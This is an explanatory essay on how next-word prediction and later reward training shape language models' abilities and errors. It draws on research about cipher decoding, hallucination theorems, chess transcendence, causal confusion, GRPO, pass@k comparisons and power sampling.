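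It's less clear how far this applies to language models. Vafa and colleagues trained their networks on one narrow kind of data, whereas human text contains street maps, physics textbooks and many problems in which the same law appears in different forms. This variety makes a general method more useful for prediction. But it also lets a model more easily learn to state Newton's law without using it to predict orbits, so a correct answer to a physics question doesn't show how the model makes its other predictions.

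### When the probable answer is wrong

Alexander uses evolution to argue that a system can outgrow the task that shaped it. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the same comparison to argue that the original task still affects the system. Human spines evolved from those of animals that walked on four legs, which is one reason people get back pain. McCoy and colleagues look for similar effects in language models by asking what a rational solution to next-word prediction would be like. They predict that it would favour probable text even when a task has only one right answer.

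In one example, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "changed" becomes "punatrq" and "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Each coded word has only one correct decoding. They encoded the odd sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which makes a more ordinary sentence but is wrong.

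Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. It gives the odds between two answers as

odds after seeing the code = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose that in this sentence "changed" is 1,000 times as probable as "chanted" before the model takes the code into account. An exact decoder would rule out "changed" as the source of "punagrq", so these prior odds wouldn't matter. But an imperfect decoder might treat "punagrq" as only 100 times more likely to be the code for "chanted" than for "changed". The odds would then be 1,000/100, or 10 to 1, in favour of "changed", and the right word, "chanted", would have a probability of only 1/11, about 9%.

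If the two words differed in two letters, and each letter gave independent evidence of 100 to 1, the combined evidence would be 10,000 to 1, and the right word would be favoured by 10 to 1. The risk of error is greatest when a rare answer closely resembles a common one.

The model's mistake would be a sensible guess in ordinary text. If the prior odds and the strength of the evidence are accurate, "changed" is the right word in ten out of eleven such cases, and a model that always followed its imperfect decoding would have a higher log loss. The guess is wrong here because the testers deliberately chose an improbable sentence. Better decoding would remove the problem, so this isn't an objection to a perfect predictor. But coded messages are so rare in text that decoding them better hardly lowers the average loss.

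McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4 when it was simply asked for the answer:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |

The models also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. Online forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, when the correct answer was a sentence about a professor. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that a model falls back on text that is probable in itself when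 it gets almost no evidence from the code.

A person who can decode a shift of 13 can usually decode a shift of 12, because the method is the same. GPT-4 hadn't learned the general method well enough to apply it directly. Asking it to work step by step raised its accuracy, although the same pattern remained. McCoy and colleagues claim only that probability affects how hard these tasks are for language models, not that the models can't do them. They would expect a similar bias towards probable text in any system that models a distribution over texts, so they don't blame left-to-right prediction in particular.

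### How reasoning models do

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early test of whether training for reasoning removes the effect. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. For example, it correctly made an acronym from the second letters of a list of words 99.9% of the time, about as reliably as from the first letters.

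The probability of the answer still affected the model's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was improbable. It again did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only on the harder messages. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for probable text could affect the reasoning as well as the final answer, for instance if the model favours a chain of thought because its conclusion sounds plausible.

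Tests on nonsense words gave some evidence of this. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked models to encode and decode text that included random strings of letters. The reasoning model QwQ-32B often wrote that its decodings might be wrong because they weren't English words, and it ran out of space before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1's output included similar doubts, but it eventually decoded its message correctly. When asked to encode the same nonsense phrase, it failed all five times, usually by swapping or changing a letter or two. This evidence is weak because Musawi and Lu could test R1 on only one phrase.

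*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a more favourable result. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is rarer in text than the shift cipher. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model, beat both. Much stronger reasoning models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how large the effect is now.

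Current systems can also avoid the problem by running a program. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a function for the cipher and then give the answer itself. The functions were correct whenever the researchers ran them, for every shift and for nonsense as well as English, but GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong. Code for a shift cipher is common, so a model can predict it reliably, and running that code decodes "chanted" as accurately as "changed".

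## Would a perfect model of human text tell the truth and act well?

In the cipher tests, the coded message determines the answer, so a perfect predictor would decode it correctly. But people often write wrong answers to questions, and a perfect predictor would have to give those answers the probability they have in real text.

### What most people would write

In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents. Suppose experts write a tenth of the texts that answer this question and are right 95% of the time. Everyone else is right 30% of the time, and all the wrong answers are "10 cents". The right answer then has probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365. A perfect model of these texts answers "10 cents" 63.5% of the time, or every time if the software always picks the most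 probable answer.

A more truthful model would have a higher log loss. The perfect model averages 0.95 bits on the answer, while a model that gave "5 cents" a probability of 0.9 would average 2.16 bits, because most people write a different answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models have repeated factual errors from their training text, though later training makes some common misconceptions rarer.

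The perfect model's probabilities also reflect how experts answer, and a suitable opening can bring this out. Suppose the question appears in a careful style that is six times as common among experts as among other writers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an expert is writing rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9:

| What the opening shows | Probability that an expert is writing | Probability of "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|
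| Nothing about the writer | 0.1 | 0.365 |
| The careful style | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| The writer is certainly an expert | 1 | 0.95 |

Adding "I am an expert" to the prompt may help less. It raises the probability of a right answer only if people who write those words are right more often than people who don't. A model that continues an expert's text also reproduces experts' mistakes. For example, a perfect model of medical writing from 1800 would often recommend bloodletting, even when continuing the text of a distinguished physician.

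### One model, many writers

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, uses this dependence on the writer as the basis for a general account of language models. It calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person crossing a room and a rock rolling down a hill but don't contain the person's goals. Likewise, one model can continue a politician's speech and then the opponent's reply without holding either position.

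The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. Better prediction therefore needn't produce wiser or kinder characters. A model that predicts fiction well has to write convincing villains and let their plans fail when the story requires it.

As the essay states, its account applies only to a model that training has turned into a pure predictor. The account explains why there is no single answer to whether a perfect model is honest, since that depends on which writers the opening makes likely. It doesn't give developers a way to get an honest writer every time.

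The mixture of possible writers also changes as the text grows. Suppose the model starts from the careful style in the table and samples "10 cents". The probability that an expert is writing drops from 0.4 to about 0.05, and the chance of a right answer to another question of the same difficulty drops from 0.56 to 0.33. Both drops are correct for predicting human text, because someone who got the first question wrong probably isn't an expert. But a user who wanted an expert's answers will now probably get those of a writer who makes mistakes.

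### Playing better than the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model that can only continue what people write can do better than the best of them. They prove that it can't with plain sampling in a simple setting, where every player is equally likely to have made the move in every position. A perfect model then plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its average result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's.

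The limit can disappear if the software picks the most probable move instead of sampling. Suppose there are three players and three equally common kinds of position, and every position has ten legal moves. Each player always finds the best move in a different kind of position and moves at random in the other two. In every position, one player finds the best move and the other two each have a 10% chance of finding it, so the best move has a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. Each of the other nine moves has a probability of about 0.07. Picking the most probable move therefore finds the best move every time, while sampling finds it 40% of the time, as often as each player does overall.

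Developers adjust a setting called temperature. At 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues trained Transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess. The models received the moves and results as text, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model trained only on games between players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

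| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the players' |

The first two models clearly outplayed everyone they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 made the model trained on players rated up to 1000 choose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. The average gain in the estimated chance of winning was only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the explanation that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake. If different players make different mistakes, none of those mistakes is the most probable move.

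Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player with mistakes added. They found less variety in the stronger players' games, although they could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, most of them in the opening.

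Picking the most probable answer helps when errors differ from person to person. It makes things worse when most people make the same mistake, as they do on the bat-and-ball question, because it removes the right answer. It also can't supply a good move that hardly anyone plays.

The chess experiment shows that training on human behaviour doesn't always cap a system at the level of the people it learned from. But a rating of 1500 is well within the human range, and Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence of new ideas that an expert couldn't have had. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts with different knowledge to study three ways a model can surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They found that several kinds of variety in the training data help.

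### When the writer knew more than the text says

A list of chess moves contains everything needed to reconstruct the board, but writers of ordinary text often leave out things they know, which can mislead a model that acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so half read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize".

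A perfect model of these records gives each box a probability of 0.5. After either box, it gives "prize" a probability of 1. Both predictions are correct for the expert. But suppose the model chooses a real box without the expert's knowledge. If it samples "box 1", it still gives "prize" a probability of 1, although the true chance is 0.5. The prediction is wrong because the text is the same whoever chooses the box, but the choice is good evidence of where the prize is only when the expert makes it.

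The mathematics of cause and effect has a notation for this difference:

p(prize given box 1) = 1

p(prize given do(box 1)) = 0.5

The "do" marks a choice that someone made without using the hidden fact. "Box 1, prize" is typical of written records, so the model's only mistake is about the real box, whose contents don't depend on what the model writes.

Feedback doesn't always correct the error quickly. In another example, a gambling machine has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Its probabilities for which lever is best depend on whether it counts the pull as the expert's choice or as its own:

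| | Lever 3 is best | Each other lever is best |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After, counting the pull as the expert's | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After, counting the pull as the model's own | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the model's choice of lever 3 multiplies the odds in that lever's favour by six, and losing only divides them by three, so the model favours lever 3 more after the loss than it did before the pull. When Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 pulls, one such model pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won only five times. In two of the three runs where the model's choices were counted as the expert's, the model settled on a wrong lever. In all three runs where they were counted as its own, it came to favour the best one.

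The same thing can happen in conversation. Restaurant staff have usually read the menu, so in human transcripts, their saying that it includes cheeseburgers is good evidence that it does. If a model generates that statement by chance, its later predictions can rely on it as though someone had checked the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food system that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice.

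Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what the right action would have been at each point. Existing records can't provide this, no matter how many there are, because the expert in them was responding to a different sequence of actions. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from records alone as an open problem. The error becomes negligible when the text makes the hidden fact clear, for example if the customer pastes in the menu.

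### Circumstances missing from the record

Missing information can mislead even someone who only reads the model's predictions and makes the choice personally. Suppose doctors give a drug only to severely ill patients, and their notes record the treatment and the result but not how ill the patient was:

| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60% | 30% |
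| Mildly ill | Never given | 90% |

A perfect model of the notes predicts recovery with probability 0.6 after the drug and 0.9 without it. Someone who used these numbers to choose a treatment would withhold the drug from severely ill patients and halve their chance of recovery.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. They also argue that text alone may not determine which situation it describes, because different situations can produce the same words. In that case, more text of the same kind doesn't settle which situation is real. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, when nothing in the question shows that this answer is wrong.

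Human text also includes reports of trials in which researchers assigned drugs at random, and textbooks that explain why ordinary medical records can mislead. A perfect model would predict those texts too, so a user could get the right advice by asking what the trials found. The difficulty is greatest for choices that nobody has tested or explained in writing.

### Facts that appear only once

A trained model also lacks facts that appear only in texts it wasn't trained on. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that this gap leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. The theorem concerns facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

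Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Cara, Dev and Eve. So three of the ten state a fact that appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this fraction, 30%, to estimate the chance that the next statement will contain a fact that hasn't appeared yet. The estimate is rough for ten statements but reliable for a large collection.

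To match real text, about 30% of the model's birthday statements should therefore be about new people. The training text doesn't contain their birthdays, so the model can only guess. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so nearly 30% of the model's birthday statements are false. It could avoid these errors by repeating only the birthdays of the five people in the collection, but then it would be a poor model of new text.

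The theorem requires the model to be calibrated. If we group statements by the probability the model gives them, the statements in each group must have that probability, on average, in real text. The bound for n training documents, which holds with 99% probability, is

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × facts/possible falsehoods − 7/√n

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, 20% of the facts appear exactly once in them, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. Then at least 19% of the model's statements are false. The proof also assumes that the documents are independent and error-free, that each states at most one such fact, and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

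Because of these conditions, the theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or invented titles of books and articles, since real titles usually appear many times in a large collection. It also doesn't apply to a perfect model, which would give every new person the right birthday. Kalai and colleagues say that a model identical to an error-free distribution would make no errors, but that learning it would take a prohibitive amount of training text.

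Their own version of the argument adds questions and answers, and treats the problem as classification. If a model gives true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability, we can use it to tell true from false. When the model is well calibrated and there are many possible falsehoods, its rate of false statements is therefore at least about twice its error rate on this classification. For facts that nobody can classify better than chance, the error rate is near one half, so nearly all the model's statements about them are false.

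This argument depends on calibration, which log loss encourages. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements it treats as likely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning. They also say that their argument applies to any method that fits a distribution over texts, not only to predicting one word at a time.

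### Saying "I don't know"

A system can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither has the answer. It never outputs a falsehood, so such errors aren't inevitable for AI systems in general.

But a system that abstains whenever it lacks a fact would be a poor model of human text. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, just as the expert knew which box to open, so "I don't know" is rare in such texts. A model that matched these texts would abstain only as often as their writers did, and admitting its ignorance more often than that would raise its log loss.

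The usual tests of finished systems also discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They propose stating a required level of confidence in each question and subtracting points for wrong answers. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then lose a point on average, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

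This change would affect how developers choose and improve systems after the first stage of training, but the predictive objective would still have no separate penalty for falsehood.

### Goals and feedback

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that predicting text gives a system no goal in the world and no feedback on what its own actions achieve. For example, if most players in a set of chess training games make a move that loses their queen in a certain position, log loss rewards a model for predicting that move, and the reward is the same whether the player went on to win or lose the game.

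Alaswad and colleagues accept that language models may keep track of situations internally, but point out that the objective doesn't require this tracking to be consistent. To test the effect of this, they created a game called FLUX, described its rules in ordinary language, and turned the rules into a simulator. Reinforcement-learning agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for language models working from text. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the position.

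The agents had the advantages of practice at the game and direct access to its state, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training objective. The experiment also provides some evidence for the other side, because the simulator came from a written description, which in this case contained the information needed to work out what each action would do.

On the simulator account, a pure predictor can still produce goal-directed behaviour, because people write about pursuing goals. A perfect model of an engineer's notes would continue them with sensible attempts to repair the machine. If software added the result of each attempt to the text, the model would use that feedback in its next prediction. But teacher forcing doesn't give the model practice at recovering from its own failed attempts.

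Another reply is to state the desired result in the prompt and ask the model what led to it. Ortega and colleagues show that this can go wrong for the same reason as with the boxes. Suppose a guide has to get to the other side of a frozen lake every day. Each morning the guide checks the ice, walks across if it is thick, which it is on half of all days, and otherwise takes the path around. The records give the route and the outcome, which is always a safe arrival, but not the thickness of the ice. Asked for a route that ends safely, a perfect model of these records chooses the ice half the time, however thin it is that day. Someone following the model's choices would fall through on a quarter of all days, although the path around is always safe.

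## How much do current systems owe to training after prediction?

A model trained to predict a guide's route across a frozen lake can copy the guide's choices without knowing what the guide knows about the ice. Developers can instead let a model make its own attempts and reward the ones that succeed. They now use reward training heavily to build assistants and agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the finished systems' ability comes from next-word prediction.

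The strongest systems of 2026 combine text prediction with reward training, tools such as software that runs code, and long chains of thought, which let a model do more computation before it answers. METR tests the whole combination on long tasks, so its results don't show how much each part contributes.

Comparing systems doesn't separate the causes either. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, asked six models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages and explained the rules in the prompt. In one language the models averaged 12%, but OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reward training for reasoning, did far better than the rest. In the other language, GPT-4o printed two-letter words slightly more reliably than o1. Reward training probably helped o1 in the first language, but o1 may have differed from the other models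 in many other ways.

A cleaner test compares one base model before and after reward training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a test on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The base model got 10.0% of its attempts right, and the reward-trained version got 19.3% with the same prompt and length limit. This isolates the effect of reward training, but only for a small model and one kind of problem.

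### How reward changes the probability of a text

Suppose a program checks each complete response and gives it a reward R, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p_base)

where p is the new model's distribution over responses and β sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into the average, over the new model's responses, of

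R(text) − β ln(p(text) / p_base(text))

which is the same as

−β ln[p(text) / (p_base(text) × exp(R(text)/β))]

The products p_base(text) × exp(R(text)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, p*, and the quantity to maximise becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p*. The best possible model is therefore

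p*(text) = p_base(text) × exp(R(text)/β) / Z

This is an energy-based model, which is hard to sample from directly. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reward training as a way to approximate it with a next-word model.

For example, let the base model give the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.01, and let β be 0.1. The correct answer's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220.3, and the wrong answers together have a weight of 0.99. The new probability of the correct answer is 220.3 / (220.3 + 0.99), or about 0.996. With the same β, rarer answers gain much less:

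| Probability in the base model | Probability after ideal reward training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 0 |

Training with reward can't make a model produce an answer that the base model gives a probability of zero. But most language models give every text some probability above zero, so in practice whether training can produce an answer depends on how rare it is. The formula also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of responses with equal rewards. If one correct proof was nine times as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards.

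Real training has to find the correct answers by sampling. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of responses to each question. The training program scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is right, it gets a score of 2.65 and the others each get −0.38. Training then makes the right response more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

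If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest questions. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. When the probability is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains any. Training can therefore almost never reinforce a very rare correct answer unless practice on other questions makes it more likely.

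### One attempt or many

Researchers disagree about whether reward training adds ability or only brings out what the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if at least one attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

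On this measure, a model can be much better in one attempt and worse in many. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| Reward-trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained further by rewarding correct answers. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. In a separate run, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training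 problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the reward-trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the reward-trained model's responses, although they checked this on only two problems.

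A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests, but the starting models used there had already received some post-training.

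The ideal formula raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem where that probability is between 0 and 1, so the reward-trained model would stay ahead however many attempts both models had. The decline at large k must therefore come from real training making some correct solutions less likely. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, restoring a small KL penalty didn't prevent this, and the penalised model did much worse than the unpenalised one when allowed 128 attempts.

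The test is also a poor measure of usefulness when nobody can check the answers. Someone asking for legal advice can't pick the one good reply out of 256. For them, a rise in the single-attempt success rate from 11% to 45% is a large gain, even if the base model could have produced the same replies with enough attempts.

By contrast, next-word prediction on another model's reasoning extended what a model could do. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on chains of thought written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. It improved because the text contained solutions that the base model rarely or never produced. But DeepSeek's developers had used reward training to make R1 good at writing such text.

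### Small steps and missing solutions

More training might change the result. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of responses per question during training from 8 to 32, the model improved slightly at large k, where each model gets many attempts at a question, but the base model still overtook it. They did not determine the effect of much larger training runs. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

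*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) replies that improving each step of a solution can make a model far more likely to solve a problem it almost never solved before. Its example is a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If reward training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

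Wang and colleagues invented problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems. They used rewards to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. The models learned to solve longer problems that they had almost never solved before. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when performance on one kind of problem falls.

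Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how low a success rate must be to count as inability. Wang and colleagues set that threshold at about 0.023. But at a rate of 0.0024, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would say that the model could already produce such a solution. The experiment does show that reward for easy problems can make harder ones solvable, so a model may still learn later from a question it now fails in all eight attempts of a group.

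In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a method for the problems that ordinary reward training can't use. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones barely within its reach or just beyond it. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the first model trained on the solutions before returning to reward training. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

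Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. A model can therefore move beyond its starting range with very little outside help. The results don't show that reward alone is enough, because the stronger model supplied the missing solutions and the model being trained learned them as text.

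### Sharpening whole texts

If reward training mostly makes good responses more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete text to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability towards the texts that were already most probable. The method requires no further training and no program to check the answers.

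Lowering the temperature also favours probable continuations, but it does so separately for each word. Suppose text A has a probability of 0.4, and three texts that begin with B have 0.2 each. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives 0.16 for A and 0.04 for each of the others, for a total of 0.28, so A's new probability is 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57.

Squaring the first-word probabilities gives a different result. They are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so A gets 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.31. The three texts that begin with B then share the rest equally:

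| | Text A | Each text beginning with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After sharpening whole texts | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| After sharpening each word | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Sharpening the probabilities one word at a time can make the most probable complete text less likely to be produced. It favours a word with many mediocre continuations over a word with one good continuation if the mediocre ones have a higher combined probability. In a proof, the favoured word might start a common approach that can lead to many different mistakes.

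Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution would require adding up probabilities for every possible text, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program picks a random point in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then divides the new draft's sharpened probability by the old one's, adjusting for how likely the model was to propose each. If the ratio is one or more, the program keeps the new draft. Otherwise, it keeps the new draft with probability equal to the ratio, so a ratio of one half means half the time.

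With a power of 4, these were the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised in mathematics:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each word | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

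On mathematics, lowering the temperature gave about two thirds of the gain from reward training, and whole-text sharpening gave 87%. Whole-text sharpening had its largest advantage over reward training in programming with a small Phi model, where Karan and Du report 73.2% against 13.4%. But reward training on mathematics had made the Phi model worse at programming than it was before, which makes that comparison less impressive.

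Sharpening also takes more computation than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that their method generated nearly nine times as many tokens on the mathematics problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a version that ran 7 to 40 times faster than theirs and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Whole-text sharpening fits the reward formula if the reward is the logarithm of the text's probability under the base model. With β = 1/3, the formula gives p_base × exp(3 ln p_base), which is p_base to the fourth power. Sharpening therefore adds no information about which answers are correct. It works only if the responses to which the base model assigns higher probability also tend to be right, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, says.

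In the bat-and-ball question, the correct answer, "5 cents", is not the most likely one. The perfect model of human answers gave it a probability of 0.365. Raising the probabilities of both answers to the fourth power, then rescaling them to sum to 1, lowers this to about 0.1. A reward for correct answers, with β = 0.1, would raise it almost to 1.

### Where the two models disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested whole-text sharpening on harder problems, comparing it with ordinary sampling at a low temperature. On the competition mathematics test, sharpening raised their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training raised it to 84.4%. Sharpening didn't help on the 2024 AIME problems. On the 2025 problems, it did about as well as always picking the most probable next token, which takes much less computation.

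Some of this failure may come from the approximation rather than the sharpened distribution. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck in repetition. Still, on problems the base model usually got wrong, sharpening didn't reproduce the gain from reward training.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the improvement. They ran the base model and the reward-trained model side by side, sampling from the base model except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed. There, they inserted the reward-trained model's choice. These insertions made up only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from reward training.

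The response always began with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, and changing nothing else, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later insertions mattered more:

| Method | Single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
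| The reward-trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

The reward-trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Writing "Wait" helps only if the model has something to reconsider. In the successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the insertions were ordinary content words.

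The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, but that figure doesn't measure its share of the credit, because each insertion changes everything the base model writes after it. The combined responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. As in the proof with one decisive token, a few choices can determine whether the rest is useful. But the base model could write most of the response once those choices were made, which suggests that next-word training had already taught it many of the necessary skills.

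Combining the base model with the reward-trained model also avoided some of the losses from reward training. Within 256 attempts, each model alone solved about 61% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. Its advantage over the reward-trained model was statistically clear, but its advantage over the base model could be due to chance. Equal numbers of attempts didn't use equal computation, because the combination ran both models at every step.

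### Reward from the start

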